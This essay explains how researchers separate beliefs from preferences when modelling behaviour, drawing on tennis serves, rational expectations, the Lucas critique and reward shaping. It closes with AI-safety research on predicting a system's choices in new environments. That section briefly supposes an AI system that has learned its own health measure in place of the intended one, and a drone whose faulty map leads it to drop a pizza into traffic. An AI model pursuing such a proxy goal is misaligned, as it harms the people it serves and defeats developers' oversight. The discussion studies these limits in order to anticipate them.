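Another way to separate beliefs from preferences is to study people whose aims are obvious. In *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis*, Anderson, Rosen and colleagues (2025) studied professional tennis players, who presumably want to win. A server can aim to the receiver's left, to his right or at his body. The best choice depends on how likely each serve is to land in and how likely the server is to win the rally if it does. The researchers estimated the true probabilities from the results of recorded serves. They inferred the server's beliefs from his choices, assuming that he tends to choose the direction he thinks is best.

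Knowing the goal was not enough by itself. There are 324 combinations of score and recent serves, so describing a server's choices and their results without restrictions would take 4,536 numbers for each pair of players. Anderson and colleagues described the results with a formula that uses only 32 numbers.

They also had to decide how far ahead a server looks. He might try to win each serve, each point or the whole service game (the series of points in which he serves). The table shows five of their ten main pairings. Its middle column gives the share of service games that each server would win if his beliefs were correct, as estimated by the model in which he plans for the whole game.

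| Server and receiver | Service games he won | Share implied by his estimated beliefs | Share with the best choice of directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nadal to Djokovic | 71% | 65% | 92% |
| Djokovic to Nadal | 83% | 80% | 94% |
| Murray to Djokovic | 72% | 58% | 87% |
| Agassi to Sampras | 87% | 72% | 94% |
| Federer to Nadal | 80% | 75% | 89% |

On these estimates, the servers could have won many more games just by aiming differently. They may have made only small errors about individual serves, because the scoring system magnifies small advantages. Raising the chance of winning each point from 50% to 55% raises the chance of winning the game from 50% to 62%. Anderson and colleagues found gains from better choices in all 99 combinations of server, receiver and court surface that they studied. But they assume that the receiver doesn't adapt, though they accept that he eventually would.

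The estimated beliefs in the table are implausibly pessimistic. Murray would have noticed that he was winning 72% of his service games against Djokovic, not 58%. The researchers rejected this model for nearly every server. In eight of the ten pairings, one of the three models did better than a purely descriptive one. That model assumed the server plans for the point in four pairings, for the single serve in three, and for the whole game in one. In the point and single-serve models, the estimated beliefs implied roughly the right share of games won but were still wrong about which serve directions worked best. Anderson and colleagues conclude that servers lose games mainly because of false beliefs rather than an inability to plan.

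The evidence that servers choose badly is stronger than the evidence about what they believe. Like INTERPOLE, the models use the same probabilities to explain both the server's choices and the results of his serves, so the estimates are a compromise between his beliefs and the truth. The models also allow for little randomness in his choices, so if he uses all three directions, the estimates will imply that he thinks all three are about equally good. But he might know that one is better and avoid it now and then so that the receiver doesn't come to expect it. He would then be giving up some points now for the sake of later games, a goal the models leave out.

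Sometimes a researcher knows the value of only one action. A reader of serialised fiction, for example, can stop at any time and then gets nothing more from the story. If stopping is worth zero and she continues 73% of the time, continuing must be worth one point to her. That point includes both her enjoyment of the next episode and the value she expects from later ones, so the researcher still needs to know her beliefs to separate the two. Rawat and Rust warn that a wrong assumption about the value of the known action gives wrong rewards even when the model fits the observed choices perfectly.

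### Asking people what they believe

The most direct solution is to ask people what they believe. Economists have traditionally been reluctant to do this because someone with nothing at stake may answer carelessly, so researchers often pay for accuracy. For example, they might pay the trader £50 minus a penalty that grows with the square of the gap between her stated probability of rain and the outcome (100% if it rains, 0% if it doesn't). If money is worth the same to her in any weather, she does best by stating her true belief.

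But if £50 is worth twice as much to her on a wet day, she has a reason to exaggerate the chance of rain, because this earns her more when it rains. If she thinks the chance of rain is one-third, her best answer is 50%, the same wrong figure we got from her bets, because the payment makes the question another bet. An unpaid answer avoids this problem, though it depends on her honesty and care.

Some theorists now accept such answers as evidence. Baccelli cites Karni and Schmeidler's *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) as the leading example of a theory that uses both what people say and what they choose. The theory allows the value of a prize to depend on the state and still gives unique probabilities, except for states in which the person finds all the prizes equally desirable. If the trader would not care which prize she won in some state, we can't infer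 from her preferences how likely she thinks that state is.

A hospital could ask the doctor what share of sick patients test negative. One in five would fit the doctor with the 90% threshold, and one in three would fit the doctor with the 75% threshold, although their records are identical. The hospital could then check her answer by watching what she does at the clinic where 80% of patients are healthy. If she said one in five, she should still test patients there, because she has never cleared anyone when she was only 80% sure. If she clears them untested, either her answer does not reflect the belief she acts on, or the hospital is wrong about how she makes decisions.

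## Is a subjective model simpler, or only more flexible?

Supporters of both kinds of model call their own parsimonious. Hüyük and colleagues describe INTERPOLE's objective as "fundamentally more parsimonious" because it doesn't require a doctor's beliefs to be accurate or her choices to be the best available. Economists praise rational expectations, which does require accurate beliefs, because it leaves the researcher no beliefs to adjust. Both are right, since INTERPOLE makes fewer assumptions and rational expectations has fewer adjustable quantities.

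### Counting assumptions and counting numbers

To describe a doctor with INTERPOLE, a researcher has to estimate her transition and observation probabilities, her starting belief, the points that fix her decision boundaries, and how strictly she keeps to those boundaries. With three states, two actions and four possible observations, that is 12 + 18 + 2 + 4 + 1 = 37 numbers. A researcher who knows the real probabilities, and assumes the doctor knows them too, has to estimate from her behaviour only the five numbers that describe her boundaries and how strictly she keeps to them.

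The two kinds of parsimony conflict because an objective model is a subjective model with the added condition that the agent's θ equals the world's φ. Dropping the condition can't make the model less likely to be true or worsen its best fit to the records. But the model then rules out less, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it.

In a hospital, the difference between the two kinds of model is smaller than the count suggests. If nobody knows the test's real error rates, a researcher who assumes that the doctor knows them still has to estimate all 37 numbers, 32 of them from the patients' results. INTERPOLE estimates the same 37, but uses the doctor's actions to help estimate all of them. It therefore makes fewer assumptions than the methods Hüyük and colleagues tested it against, and has no more quantities to estimate. In a laboratory task, the experimenter already knows the environment,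 so any false beliefs in the model are additional quantities to estimate.

Economists value the missing quantities because their absence makes a theory easier to refute. In the pig market, the price is $150 minus $1 for every thousand pigs, and farmers raise 500 pigs for each dollar of the price they expect. Suppose disease kills 15,000 pigs one year, and half of any such loss usually recurs the next. Farmers with rational expectations will expect $105. At that price they raise 52,500 pigs, lose 7,500, bring 45,000 to market and get $105. In general,

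expected rise in price = ρ × (pigs lost last year) / (β + γ)

where ρ is the share of the loss that recurs, and β and γ are how strongly buyers and farmers respond to the price. Counting pigs in thousands, this is 0.5 × 15 / (1 + 0.5) = 5.

With an objective model, a researcher's estimate of ρ from veterinary records also determines what the farmers expect. If they raise 50,000 pigs or 55,000, the theory is wrong. With a subjective model, the researcher could give the farmers a ρ of their own and conclude that they expect none of the loss to recur, or all of it. Economists call the link between the disease records and the farmers' decisions a cross-equation restriction. In *An Interview with Thomas J. Sargent* (Evans and Honkapohja, 2005), Sargent says the "big deal" about rational expectations is these restrictions and the disappearance of free parameters for expectations.

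### The case for discipline

Sargent also told his interviewers that rational expectations imposes a "communism of models", in which the agents, the econometrician and God all share one model. He acknowledged that economists therefore can't use such a theory to discuss disagreements between people about how the economy works. For the same reason, they couldn't use it to describe two doctors who disagree about a test.

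Even so, Sargent (2008) recommended only cautious departures from rational expectations, because there is "an infinite number of ways to be wrong". He credited the economist Christopher Sims with the warning that anyone who leaves rational expectations enters a "wilderness". But Moll (2025), *The Trouble with Rational Expectations in Heterogeneous Agent Models*, points out that the wilderness in Sims (1980), *Macroeconomics and Reality*, is instead "disequilibrium economics", the study of markets where prices adjust too slowly to balance supply and demand.

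Sims recognized that beliefs cause a problem, because once expectations matter, almost anything in the newspapers could affect demand. The weather in Brazil has no effect on how much Americans like coffee, but they may stockpile it when they read about a Brazilian frost. Assuming rational expectations limits the possibilities, because a frost can then affect demand only by changing the best forecast of the price.

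But Sims also called rational expectations "deeply subversive of identification". Suppose a firm has to hire workers before it knows the demand for its product, and demand varies unpredictably around a constant average. A firm with rational expectations always expects the average, so it always hires the same number. Assuming rational expectations therefore removes the adjustable beliefs from the model, but makes it impossible to estimate from the firm's records how it would respond if it expected demand to rise.

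In 2012 the psychologists Jeffrey Bowers and Colin Davis accused Bayesian psychologists of telling "just-so stories". They complained that researchers who choose the priors, the reliability of the evidence and the rewards after seeing the results can make a Bayesian model fit almost anything. In *On Agentic Behavioral Modeling*, Ostwald, Bruckner and colleagues (2026) accept a similar point about rewards. A researcher with enough freedom to choose what the agent is trying to minimise can make any policy optimal without explaining it.

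Griffiths and Tenenbaum attributed the students' overestimates about pharaohs to a mistaken belief, which they measured independently by asking other students. If they had chosen that belief just because it fit the overestimates, their explanation would have been a clear example of the flexibility Bowers and Davis criticise.

### Flexibility in other places

A model with no adjustable beliefs may have other things to adjust. Sargent describes how data on consumption contradicted a standard theory of investment returns. In that theory, the weight an investor gives to a pound received in some future state, relative to that state's true probability, is

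patience × (value of an extra pound then / value now) × (believed probability / true probability)

Under rational expectations, the last ratio is one. When the theory failed, some economists kept the ratio at one and changed the investor's preferences, for example by making her satisfaction depend on her past consumption. Others let the ratio vary, as Lars Hansen did in 2007 by adding a single parameter for how far beliefs depart from the truth. A fair comparison has to count the parameters added to preferences as well as those added to beliefs.

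Researchers can also relax the test. Sargent recalls in the interview that, after about five years of formal tests on rational expectations models, Robert Lucas and Edward Prescott both told him the tests were "rejecting too many good models". Many economists turned to calibration, in which they try to match some features of the data and set others aside. Sargent thinks this was sensible while they were still learning to build the models. But calibration weakens the argument from discipline, since having nothing to adjust is a virtue only if researchers count a model's failures against it.

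Sean Tauber and colleagues proposed a different response in 2017, distinguishing Bayesian models that claim people reason optimally from those that only describe how people reason. In a descriptive model, the prior is part of the psychological theory. Researchers can estimate it from people's answers, without claiming that it matches the world, and then compare the model with its rivals. This concedes a good deal to Bowers and Davis, because such a model isn't evidence that people reason optimally. The model is still flexible, but its flexibility is explicit, so researchers can penalise it.

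Modellers can also limit this flexibility by making beliefs follow from evidence. Timothy Cogley and Sargent did this to explain American inflation in the 1970s. In 1960, the government in their model gave a 98% probability to a theory in which higher inflation permanently lowers unemployment, and 1% to each of two rival theories. It then updated these beliefs by applying Bayes' rule to the actual data. By the early 1970s it was almost sure of a rival theory under which zero inflation was the best policy. It still chose high inflation, because the theories it now thought improbable predicted a disaster if it brought inflation down.

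Cogley and Sargent could not pick a convenient belief for each year, but they did choose the starting probabilities, and they had to give some weight in 1960 to two theories that nobody had yet invented.

### Forecasting everyone's wealth

Moll objects that rational expectations would require agents to work out too much. Someone considering a mortgage needs to forecast interest rates. In models where households differ in income and wealth, those rates depend on how wealth is spread across the population. A household with rational expectations knows this, so it forecasts interest rates by forecasting the entire distribution of income and wealth. To do that, it has to know how every other household will decide what to save.

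Even an approximate description of the distribution can take 100,000 numbers. Mathematicians have nicknamed the resulting equation the "Monster equation", and economists with powerful computers struggle to solve it. Moll, whose essay appeared in *The Economic Journal* in November 2025, finds it implausible that ordinary households solve it. A popular shortcut assumes that households forecast only a summary such as average wealth, but he knows of no evidence that people predict interest rates this way.

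He proposes that households in these models should forecast prices directly, for instance from current prices. Any forecasting rule would have to make the models easier to solve, agree with the evidence on what people expect, and let beliefs change when the economy or government policy changes.

The demand for easier models excludes some theories with very few adjustable quantities. In Xavier Gabaix's theory of cognitive discounting,

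expected price = usual price + m × (rational forecast − usual price)

If m is 0.6, pig farmers who ought to expect $105 instead of the usual $100 will expect $103. The theory adds only one number to rational expectations, but you have to calculate the $105 before you can calculate the $103.

A defender could reply that Muth never claimed people do the economist's calculations. Households might reach nearly the right forecast by some rule of thumb. That is possible but needs evidence, and it would not help the economists who can't solve the equation. Moll admits that the case for his own alternatives is still speculative.

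### When is an extra belief worth having?

Statisticians have several ways to decide whether an adjustable quantity improves a model enough to justify including it. We can illustrate three of them with the driver who chooses between a bridge and a detour. Suppose we know that she cares only about time, and that three minutes count as one point. In the objective model, she knows that the bridge is closed on 1% of days, and she takes the detour on 18% of days. In the subjective model, she may believe the figure is 1%, 10%, 20% or 30%, and we consider these beliefs equally likely before seeing what she does. She would then take the detour on 18%, 42%, 73% or 91% of days, respectively.

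The **marginal likelihood** is the probability that a model gives to the data, averaged over the values its adjustable quantities might have:

P(data | model) = Σ_θ P(data | θ) p(θ)

For quantities that vary continuously, an integral replaces the sum. A flexible model divides its probability among many possible behaviours. If three of the four possible beliefs predict the driver's choices badly, they lower the average even though the fourth predicts them well.

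**WAIC**, the widely applicable information criterion, estimates how well a model would predict new data. For observations y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

WAIC = −2 Σᵢ [ln (mean of P(yᵢ | θ)) − variance of ln P(yᵢ | θ)]

The mean and variance are taken over the values of θ that remain plausible after seeing the data. If the probability of an observation differs widely across those values, the variance and the penalty are large. A lower WAIC is better. Straub and Rothkopf used WAIC to compare their four models of tracking.

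**Cross-validation** tests prediction directly. The researcher leaves out one day, fits the model to the rest, records the probability it gives to the driver's choice on the omitted day, and repeats this for every day.

The table applies all three to two possible records of ten days. The cross-validation figures are geometric means.

| | Detour on 3 days | Detour on 7 days |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of her choices, objective model | 0.00142 | 0.000003 |
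| Probability under the best-fitting belief | 0.00166 (10%) | 0.00217 (20%) |
| Marginal likelihood, subjective model | 0.00078 | 0.00074 |
| WAIC, objective model | 13.1 | 25.4 |
| WAIC, subjective model | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| Cross-validation, objective model | 52% | 28% |
| Cross-validation, subjective model | 41% | 54% |

If she takes the detour on three days, the extra belief parameter isn't worth adding. A belief of 10% fits her choices slightly better than the truth does, but the marginal likelihood favours the objective model by 1.8 to 1, and the other measures favour it too. In cross-validation, the best-fitting belief is 1% when we leave out a day when she took the detour, and 10% when we leave out a day when she took the bridge. We therefore always predict the omitted choice with the less suitable of the two estimates.

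If she takes the detour on seven days, the marginal likelihood of the subjective model is about 240 times that of the objective one, because someone who knew how rarely the bridge closes would hardly ever take the detour that often.

The marginal likelihood also depends on which beliefs the researcher thought possible beforehand. If he had also included 40%, 50%, 60% and 70%, the odds would fall from 240 to about 120, because half of the prior probability would have gone to beliefs that predict her choices badly. WAIC and cross-validation would barely change. A researcher who reports a marginal likelihood should therefore explain how he chose the range of beliefs.

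### How much was there to explain?

These measures rank models, but the best of several models may still be poor. In 2022 Drew Fudenberg, Jon Kleinberg, Annie Liang and Sendhil Mullainathan proposed a measure called completeness, which is the share of the predictable variation that a model captures:

completeness = (E_naive − E_model) / (E_naive − E_best)

Each E is an average prediction error. E_naive is the error of a simple baseline, and E_best is the error of the best possible prediction using the same information. Researchers can estimate E_best by machine learning or from very large samples.

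Suppose the driver takes the detour on 90% of wet days and 50% of dry ones, and half of all days are wet. Always predicting 50% gives an average squared error of 0.25. A model with one fixed belief about the bridge can match her overall rate of 70%, which lowers the error to 0.21. A model that also uses the weather can reach 0.17, the lowest possible error. The fixed-belief model therefore achieves 0.04 of the possible 0.08 reduction in error, so its completeness is 50%, even though it matches her overall rate exactly.

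Fudenberg and his co-authors found that existing theories differ widely in how much of the predictable variation in behaviour they capture. Cumulative prospect theory, in which people give distorted weight to probabilities when valuing gambles, captured about 95% of it in one set of experiments. Theories based on a mistaken belief about chance captured less than a fifth of the predictable variation in the sequences people produce when asked to imitate a fair coin. In one such theory, people treat tosses like draws from an urn without replacement, so they think tails is more likely after heads. People may well hold that belief, but most of the pattern in their sequences must come from something else.

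High completeness can also mean that a theory would fit anything. Fudenberg, Wayne Gao and Liang therefore added a measure called restrictiveness. They generate artificial data that satisfy a few basic conditions, such as that people prefer more money to less, fit the theory to many such data sets, and calculate

restrictiveness = average error of the fitted theory / average error of the baseline

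A value near zero means the theory can fit almost anything, and a value near one means it fits artificial data hardly better than the baseline. Cumulative prospect theory scored only about 0.3, so some of its success with real people reflects its flexibility. Counting its adjustable quantities would not have revealed this flexibility, because it has few of them.

A model's restrictiveness also depends on the experiment. If the driver always faces the same commute, some belief about the bridge will match almost any rate of detours above 16%. If roadworks then double the delay, the same belief has to match her behaviour both before and after, which is much harder.

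### Accurate actions and accurate beliefs

All these measures concern fidelity to actions, meaning how closely a model matches what the agent does, and they can't establish fidelity to beliefs. A dislike of the bridge can explain the driver's choices as well as a false belief can, so replacing the four beliefs with four suitable levels of dislike, starting from none, would leave every figure in the table unchanged. The odds of 240 to 1 show that the model needs another number, but they don't show that this number describes a belief.

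Two models can even agree on every choice while one contains probabilities and the other doesn't. Ostwald and colleagues prove this for a task in which people learn which of two options pays off more often. A Bayesian's expectation there follows the same path as a simple learning rule,

new estimate = old estimate + rate × (outcome − old estimate)

as long as the rate changes in the right way. Take someone who begins by considering every chance of a payoff equally likely. Her estimate starts at 1/2, and the rates are 1/3, 1/4, 1/5 and so on. After one payoff both methods give 2/3. A researcher can't tell from such choices whether she keeps track of her uncertainty or just learns more slowly as she goes on.

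Recent models of behaviour often do without beliefs altogether. Nicoletti and Celani fitted theirs to rats that heard clicks on both sides and got water for choosing the side with more. A model with four internal states, two for listening and two for choosing, reproduced about 4,500 trials closely. It amounts to a running score in which a click on the right counts as +1 and one on the left as −1:

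new score = 0.79 × old score + 0.21 × click

A click that the rat heard ten clicks ago counts about a tenth as much as the latest one, although an ideal rat would count them equally. The rat may mistakenly believe that the busier side can change during a trial, which would make old clicks out of date. Or it may forget them. We can predict the rat's choices with the four-state model without knowing which explanation is right. Adding a fifth state improved the fit, partly by making the modelled rat slower to change its mind.

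Nicoletti and Celani also studied mice choosing between two ports. One port gave water 80% of the time and the other 20%, and these probabilities had a 2% chance of swapping after each trial. Four internal states were again enough to reproduce how often the mice chose the better port and how quickly they switched. The states form a line, from a firm preference for one port to a firm preference for the other. The mouse moves towards an end when it gets water and towards the middle when it doesn't.

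That looks like a rough scale of belief. A Bayesian mouse that is 90% sure of the left port will be 68% sure after one failure there and 36% sure after two, so it should switch after the second. A researcher needs only four numbers to describe such a mouse, even one with false beliefs: how often it thinks each of the two kinds of port gives a reward, how often it thinks they swap, and how randomly it chooses. The four-state model is minimal in its number of internal states, but it has 55 numbers that can vary independently. For the mice, Nicoletti and Celani report a comparison with hidden Markov models, in which past actions don't affect the internal state. That comparison doesn't show whether the four-state model predicts better than the Bayesian one.

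In 2025 Li Ji-An, Marcus Benna and Marcelo Mattar fitted neural networks with only one to four units to behaviour in six reward-learning tasks. The networks often predicted the choices of individual people and animals better than standard models did, including Bayesian ones. The networks have more adjustable parameters, but the models were compared on choices that weren't used to fit them, so the networks' advantage can't come from flexibility alone and must partly reflect a regularity in the behaviour that the Bayesian models didn't capture.

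A gap like that doesn't show what the model is missing. The animal might have a different false belief, a habit of repeating its last choice, or a way of updating that departs from Bayes' rule. Closing the gap wouldn't prove that the animal holds the beliefs the model attributes to it, either. Ostwald and colleagues, like Hüyük and colleagues, test their methods on simulated agents. For a real agent, the researcher also needs evidence about the belief itself, such as the students' estimates of how long a pharaoh reigned.

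## What can beliefs predict when the environment changes?

A city council wants more drivers to use the bridge, which is closed only one day in a hundred. One driver takes the detour on 73% of days. She may think the bridge is closed one day in five and care only about time. Or she may know the true figure but dislike the bridge enough to drive 7.6 extra minutes to avoid it.

The council could put up a sign giving the real closure rate, or charge a toll on the detour that she would mind as much as 7.6 minutes of driving. The table shows how often she would then take the detour, assuming she believes the sign.

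| | False belief about closures | Dislike of the bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 73% | 73% |
| With the sign | 18% | 73% |
| With the toll | 18% | 18% |

If she has a false belief, the sign is better because it saves her time without charging her anything. If she dislikes the bridge, only the toll will change what she does, but it will make her worse off by her own standards. The council would then need another reason to impose it, such as reducing noise along the detour.

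The council needs her beliefs to predict what she will do, and the real closure rate to predict what will happen to her. If she has the false belief, she expects her commute to average 25.8 minutes, but it actually averages 23.8, and the sign would cut that to 21.2. The council also needs the real rate to know that her belief is mistaken and to advise her to use the bridge.

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, describes a drone that has the harmless goal of delivering a pizza, but whose map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. We can use the drone's map to predict where it will fly, but we need to know about the real highway to predict that it will put the pizza down in traffic. A better goal would not help, because the error is in the map.

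### When a policy changes what people expect

The sign is meant to change a belief, but many policies change beliefs as a side effect. By the 1970s, economists were fitting equations to people's past behaviour and using them to simulate new policies. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), objected that people's decision rules depend on what they expect. Applying the old equations to a new policy therefore assumes that people will keep the same expectations even though what they are trying to predict has changed. This objection became known as the Lucas critique.

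Lucas accepted that the equations made good short-term forecasts. But he pointed out that forecasters kept refitting them and correcting for recent errors, which suggested that the behaviour the equations described was drifting. A model could forecast the next few months well and still be useless for judging a new policy.

One of his examples is a tax credit for firms that buy machines. Suppose a machine costs $100, loses 15% of its value to wear each year, and ties up money that costs the firm 14% a year. The cost of using it for a year is the price plus interest, minus the worn machine's value at the end of the year. Without a credit, this cost is $114 − $85 = $29.

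A $10 credit reduces the price to $90, or $102.60 with interest. If the credit is permanent, next year's buyers will get it too, so the worn machine will be worth 85% of $90, or $76.50, and the year's use costs $26.10. If the credit is about to end, the worn machine will be worth $85, and the year's use costs $17.60.

| What firms expect of the credit | Cost without it | Cost with it | Difference |
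|---|---|---|---|
| Almost never starts, but then stays | $29.00 | $26.10 | $2.90 |
| Starts with a 20% chance each year and lasts one year | $30.70 | $17.60 | $13.10 |
| Comes and goes every other year | $37.50 | $17.60 | $19.90 |

(The costs in the first column rise because a firm that buys without the credit risks seeing its machine lose value when the credit arrives.)

In Lucas's model, the extra investment is proportional to the difference in the last column. The occasional credit therefore has about 4.5 times the effect of the permanent one, and the alternating credit about 7 times. Robert Hall and Dale Jorgenson had earlier treated every change as permanent, so their estimates could not be used to predict the effect of a temporary credit.

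Lucas's critique starts from what firms believe, but his solution was an objective model, which works out those beliefs from the new policy. He thought this would work if the policy followed a stable rule and firms understood it. He saw no way to forecast the effects of a policy that depends on fooling people.

### How quickly do beliefs catch up?

Suppose the bridge really was closed one day in five, and the driver knew it. The city then repairs the bridge without telling anyone, and the closure rate falls to one day in a hundred. Under rational expectations, she would immediately cut her use of the detour from 73% of days to 18%, which is implausible. It is also implausible that she would keep using it on 73% of days indefinitely, as a researcher would predict if he carried her old belief forward.

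She will probably learn from her own trips. Suppose she treats her old estimate as if it came from 20 crossings with four closures, and adds each new crossing to the record. After 20 more crossings with no closures, her estimate will be 4/40, or 10%, and she will take the detour on 42% of days. Those 20 crossings will take about 47 commutes, because she rarely uses the bridge at first. If she treated her old estimate as if it came from 200 crossings, reaching 10% would take about 460 commutes.

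Subjective beliefs can therefore explain why people adjust slowly, which Lucas also thought they usually do. But her starting belief of 20% is not enough to predict whether she will take 47 commutes or 460 to adjust. If a researcher can see what she did before choosing how quickly her beliefs change, his model will explain any delay, so it doesn't predict how long she will take.

Lucas made a similar complaint about theories of spending. In Milton Friedman's theory, people spend more of a rise in income if they expect it to last. Lucas wrote that the theory "lacks content" if people can believe anything about how long the rise will last. Friedman made it testable by assuming that people know how much of the variation in their income is temporary.

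A subjective model therefore needs a theory of how beliefs will change. Moll includes this among his requirements for a replacement for rational expectations and discusses several candidates. In least-squares learning, people in effect fit a line to past data and refit it as new data arrive. In reinforcement learning, they revise their estimate of an action's value based on what follows it. Surveys can provide evidence of how people's expectations change. Woodford's *Macroeconomic Analysis without the Rational Expectations Hypothesis* (2013) reviews alternatives to rational expectations and reconsiders standard results about monetary and fiscal policy under them.

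A learning rule makes predictions about new policies, but the Lucas critique can apply to the rule too. A driver in a city that keeps closing and repairing its bridges has good reason to give recent crossings more weight, so a new maintenance policy could change how fast she learns. Moll asks only for "some" immunity to the critique, which seems realistic.

### Rewards that fit the past equally well

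Suppose instead that the city announces the repair and the driver believes it. We now know her beliefs before and after, but we may still be unable to predict what she will do.

One explanation of the driver's old behaviour is that she minds every minute of her journey, including the 40-minute wait when the bridge is closed. With a closure expected one day in five, she expected the bridge route to average 20 + 0.2 × 40 = 28 minutes, compared with 25 for the detour. Another explanation is that she doesn't mind waiting, because she listens to the radio, but dislikes the bridge itself as much as 8 minutes of driving. The 20-minute bridge route is then as bad for her as 28 minutes of driving, so both explanations predict that she takes the detour on 73% of days. After the repair, she expects closures on only 1% of days. If the first explanation is right, she now expects the bridge route to average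 20.4 minutes and should take the detour on 18% of days. If the second is right, she dislikes the bridge as much as before and should still take the detour on 73% of days.

The second account works only because 8 minutes is 20% of 40. It removes the cost of waiting and charges her the average cost in advance. By Cao and colleagues' formula, we can replace any reward R, without changing the behaviour it predicts, with

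R′(s, a) = R(s, a) + v(s) − β Σₛ′ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

where β is the agent's patience and v can be any function of the state. In the example, v is worth 40 minutes when she is waiting at the closed bridge and zero otherwise. But R′ has the old T built into it, so the two rewards can predict different behaviour once T changes.

Engineers use a related technique, called reward shaping, to help artificial agents learn, for instance by giving a robot a small bonus for each step towards its goal. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved in 1999 that a bonus of βv(s′) − v(s) doesn't change which policy is best, whatever the transition probabilities are. The bonus depends on the state the agent actually reaches, so it adjusts when the environment changes. For example, a driver might not mind waiting, but dislike finding the bridge closed as much as she dislikes 40 minutes of driving. She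 would behave like the driver who minds the wait, however often the bridge closed.

We can make some predictions without knowing which reward is right. Suppose the city charges a toll on the bridge instead of repairing it, and the driver minds the toll as much as 3 minutes of driving. Under both accounts, crossing the bridge is now as bad as 31 minutes of driving, and both predict the detour on 88% of days. In general, adding the same known amount to R and R′ keeps them equivalent as long as the environment and the agent's beliefs about it stay the same. This is also why the toll on the detour had the same effect on the driver with the false belief and the driver who disliked the bridge.

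Governments often want predictions about policies they have never tried. Rawat and Rust describe a study of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had varied too little for past data to show how people would respond to a cut, so the researchers estimated what people want from cars and simulated the market under other taxes. They found that a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol could make most Danes better off, raise more revenue and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Forecasting is easier because the tax is a known addition to the price, but a cut would also change resale prices, so the forecast also depends on what owners expect those prices to be.

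### What will an AI system do somewhere new?

Developers of AI systems face a similar problem when they have records of a system's behaviour in training but none from the environment where they want to use it. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out what we can infer from such records. They assume that the system behaves as if it had a causal model of the world and chose the best decision according to that model. A causal model describes how events come about, so it also implies what would happen if someone intervened to change one.

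The system's model need not be true, but Bellot and colleagues assume that it is grounded in the training environment. This means that, for every decision d the system could take there,

P̂_d(V) = P_d(V)

where V stands for all the recorded variables, P̂_d for the probabilities in the system's model and P_d for the real ones. A system that has tried every decision many times could plausibly have learned these probabilities. It might still be wrong about why the results came out as they did.

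In their main example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. Whether a treatment works depends on the patient's blood pressure and on other factors that nobody records. There are five equally common kinds of patient:

| Kind of patient | Blood pressure | Does A work? | Does B work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | No | Yes |
| 2 | Low | No | Yes |
| 3 | Low | Yes | No |
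| 4 | High | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | Low | No | No |

The system can't observe which kind a patient is, but it has learned that A works for 40% of patients and B for 60%, and how often each treatment works at each level of blood pressure. Its developers are now considering using it for patients who take a second drug, which keeps blood pressure high in everyone who takes it.

The drug changes nothing for kinds 1 and 4. But the system has never seen patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5 with high blood pressure, so it could believe almost anything about them. Bellot and colleagues give two models that agree perfectly with the training records:

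| | A works for | B works for | Best treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, both models | 40% | 60% | B |
| With the drug, first model | 20% | 80% | B |
| With the drug, second model | 80% | 40% | A |

The developers can't tell which of these models the system has, so they can't tell which treatment it will choose.

### Ruling out a decision

Sometimes developers can still be sure that a system will not take a particular decision d*. They need to find another decision d that would be better according to every model consistent with training. Let z be the value that the intervention imposes, in this case high blood pressure. The worst case for d is that it fails for every patient whose blood pressure the drug changes, while d* works for all of them. If the system knows nothing else about the patient, the advantage of d over d* must be at least

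P_d(z and success) + P_d*(z and failure) − 1

with both probabilities taken from training. Bellot and colleagues prove that the developers can rule out d* if this number is above zero for some d, and that otherwise they can't. They also give a version for systems that know more about each patient.

In training, 40% of patients had high blood pressure and would recover with B, while 20% had high blood pressure and would not recover with A. The advantage of B over A is therefore at least 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. By the same calculation, the advantage of A over B is at least 0.2 + 0 − 1 = −0.8. So the system might expect B to work for up to 80 more patients in every 100 than A does, or for up to 40 fewer. Since neither lower bound is above zero, the developers can't rule out either treatment.

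The result depends heavily on how many patients the intervention affects. Among the patients who already had high blood pressure, B works for 20 more than A per 100 patients overall, but A could work and B fail for all of the other 60. Suppose instead that 90 patients in 100 had high blood pressure in training, and that B worked for 60 of them and A for 30. Even if only A worked for the other 10, B would be ahead by 30 − 10 = 20 patients, so the developers could be sure that the system would not choose A.

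Training in more environments can narrow the bounds. If the system learns that something about blood pressure will be different, but not what, the bounds widen to −1 and the developers can't rule anything out. The bounds also widen if the system's probabilities are slightly wrong. When Bellot and colleagues allowed errors of up to 0.1, their estimates of the bounds fell to −0.55 and −0.88.

These calculations assume that the developers know the system's goal. The system may instead have learned its own measure of health, which usually but not always agrees with the medical measure. If a patient who is healthy by the medical measure is at least 90% likely to be healthy by the system's measure, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. If the developers know nothing about how the two measures are related, both bounds are −1.

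Some of the system's beliefs would stay hidden even if nothing in the environment changed. Suppose a treatment works for 60% of patients in one group. The system could believe that if the same patients had belonged to another group, the treatment would have worked for anything from 60 fewer to 40 more in every 100. Its behaviour therefore can't show whether it considers its decisions fair in this sense.

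### Between true models and free beliefs

Grounding is a middle position between assuming that an agent has a true model and allowing it any beliefs. If the system could believe anything, the advantage of B over A could lie anywhere from −1 to 1. Grounding narrows this range to between −0.4 and 0.8. If the system had the true causal model and the developers knew that model, they could calculate the advantage exactly. But if the developers have only the training records, assuming the system knows the truth doesn't help them, because either of the two models could be the true one.

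Grounding is still a demanding assumption, because the agent has to be right about the results of every decision it could take. The doctor who trusts her test too much is not grounded, even in her own clinic. The driver who always takes the detour is not grounded either, and the same is true of the overconfident manager, who correctly predicts his output only for the effort he has settled on. The assumption is easier to defend for an AI system that explored widely during training than for most people.

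### Agents that cope with change

A thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of how heating works. But if someone connects it to an air conditioner instead of a heater, it will keep cooling a room that is already too cold. Levine uses this example to introduce *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024), which proves that an agent which makes good decisions under a large enough range of changes must have learned an approximately correct causal model of its environment.

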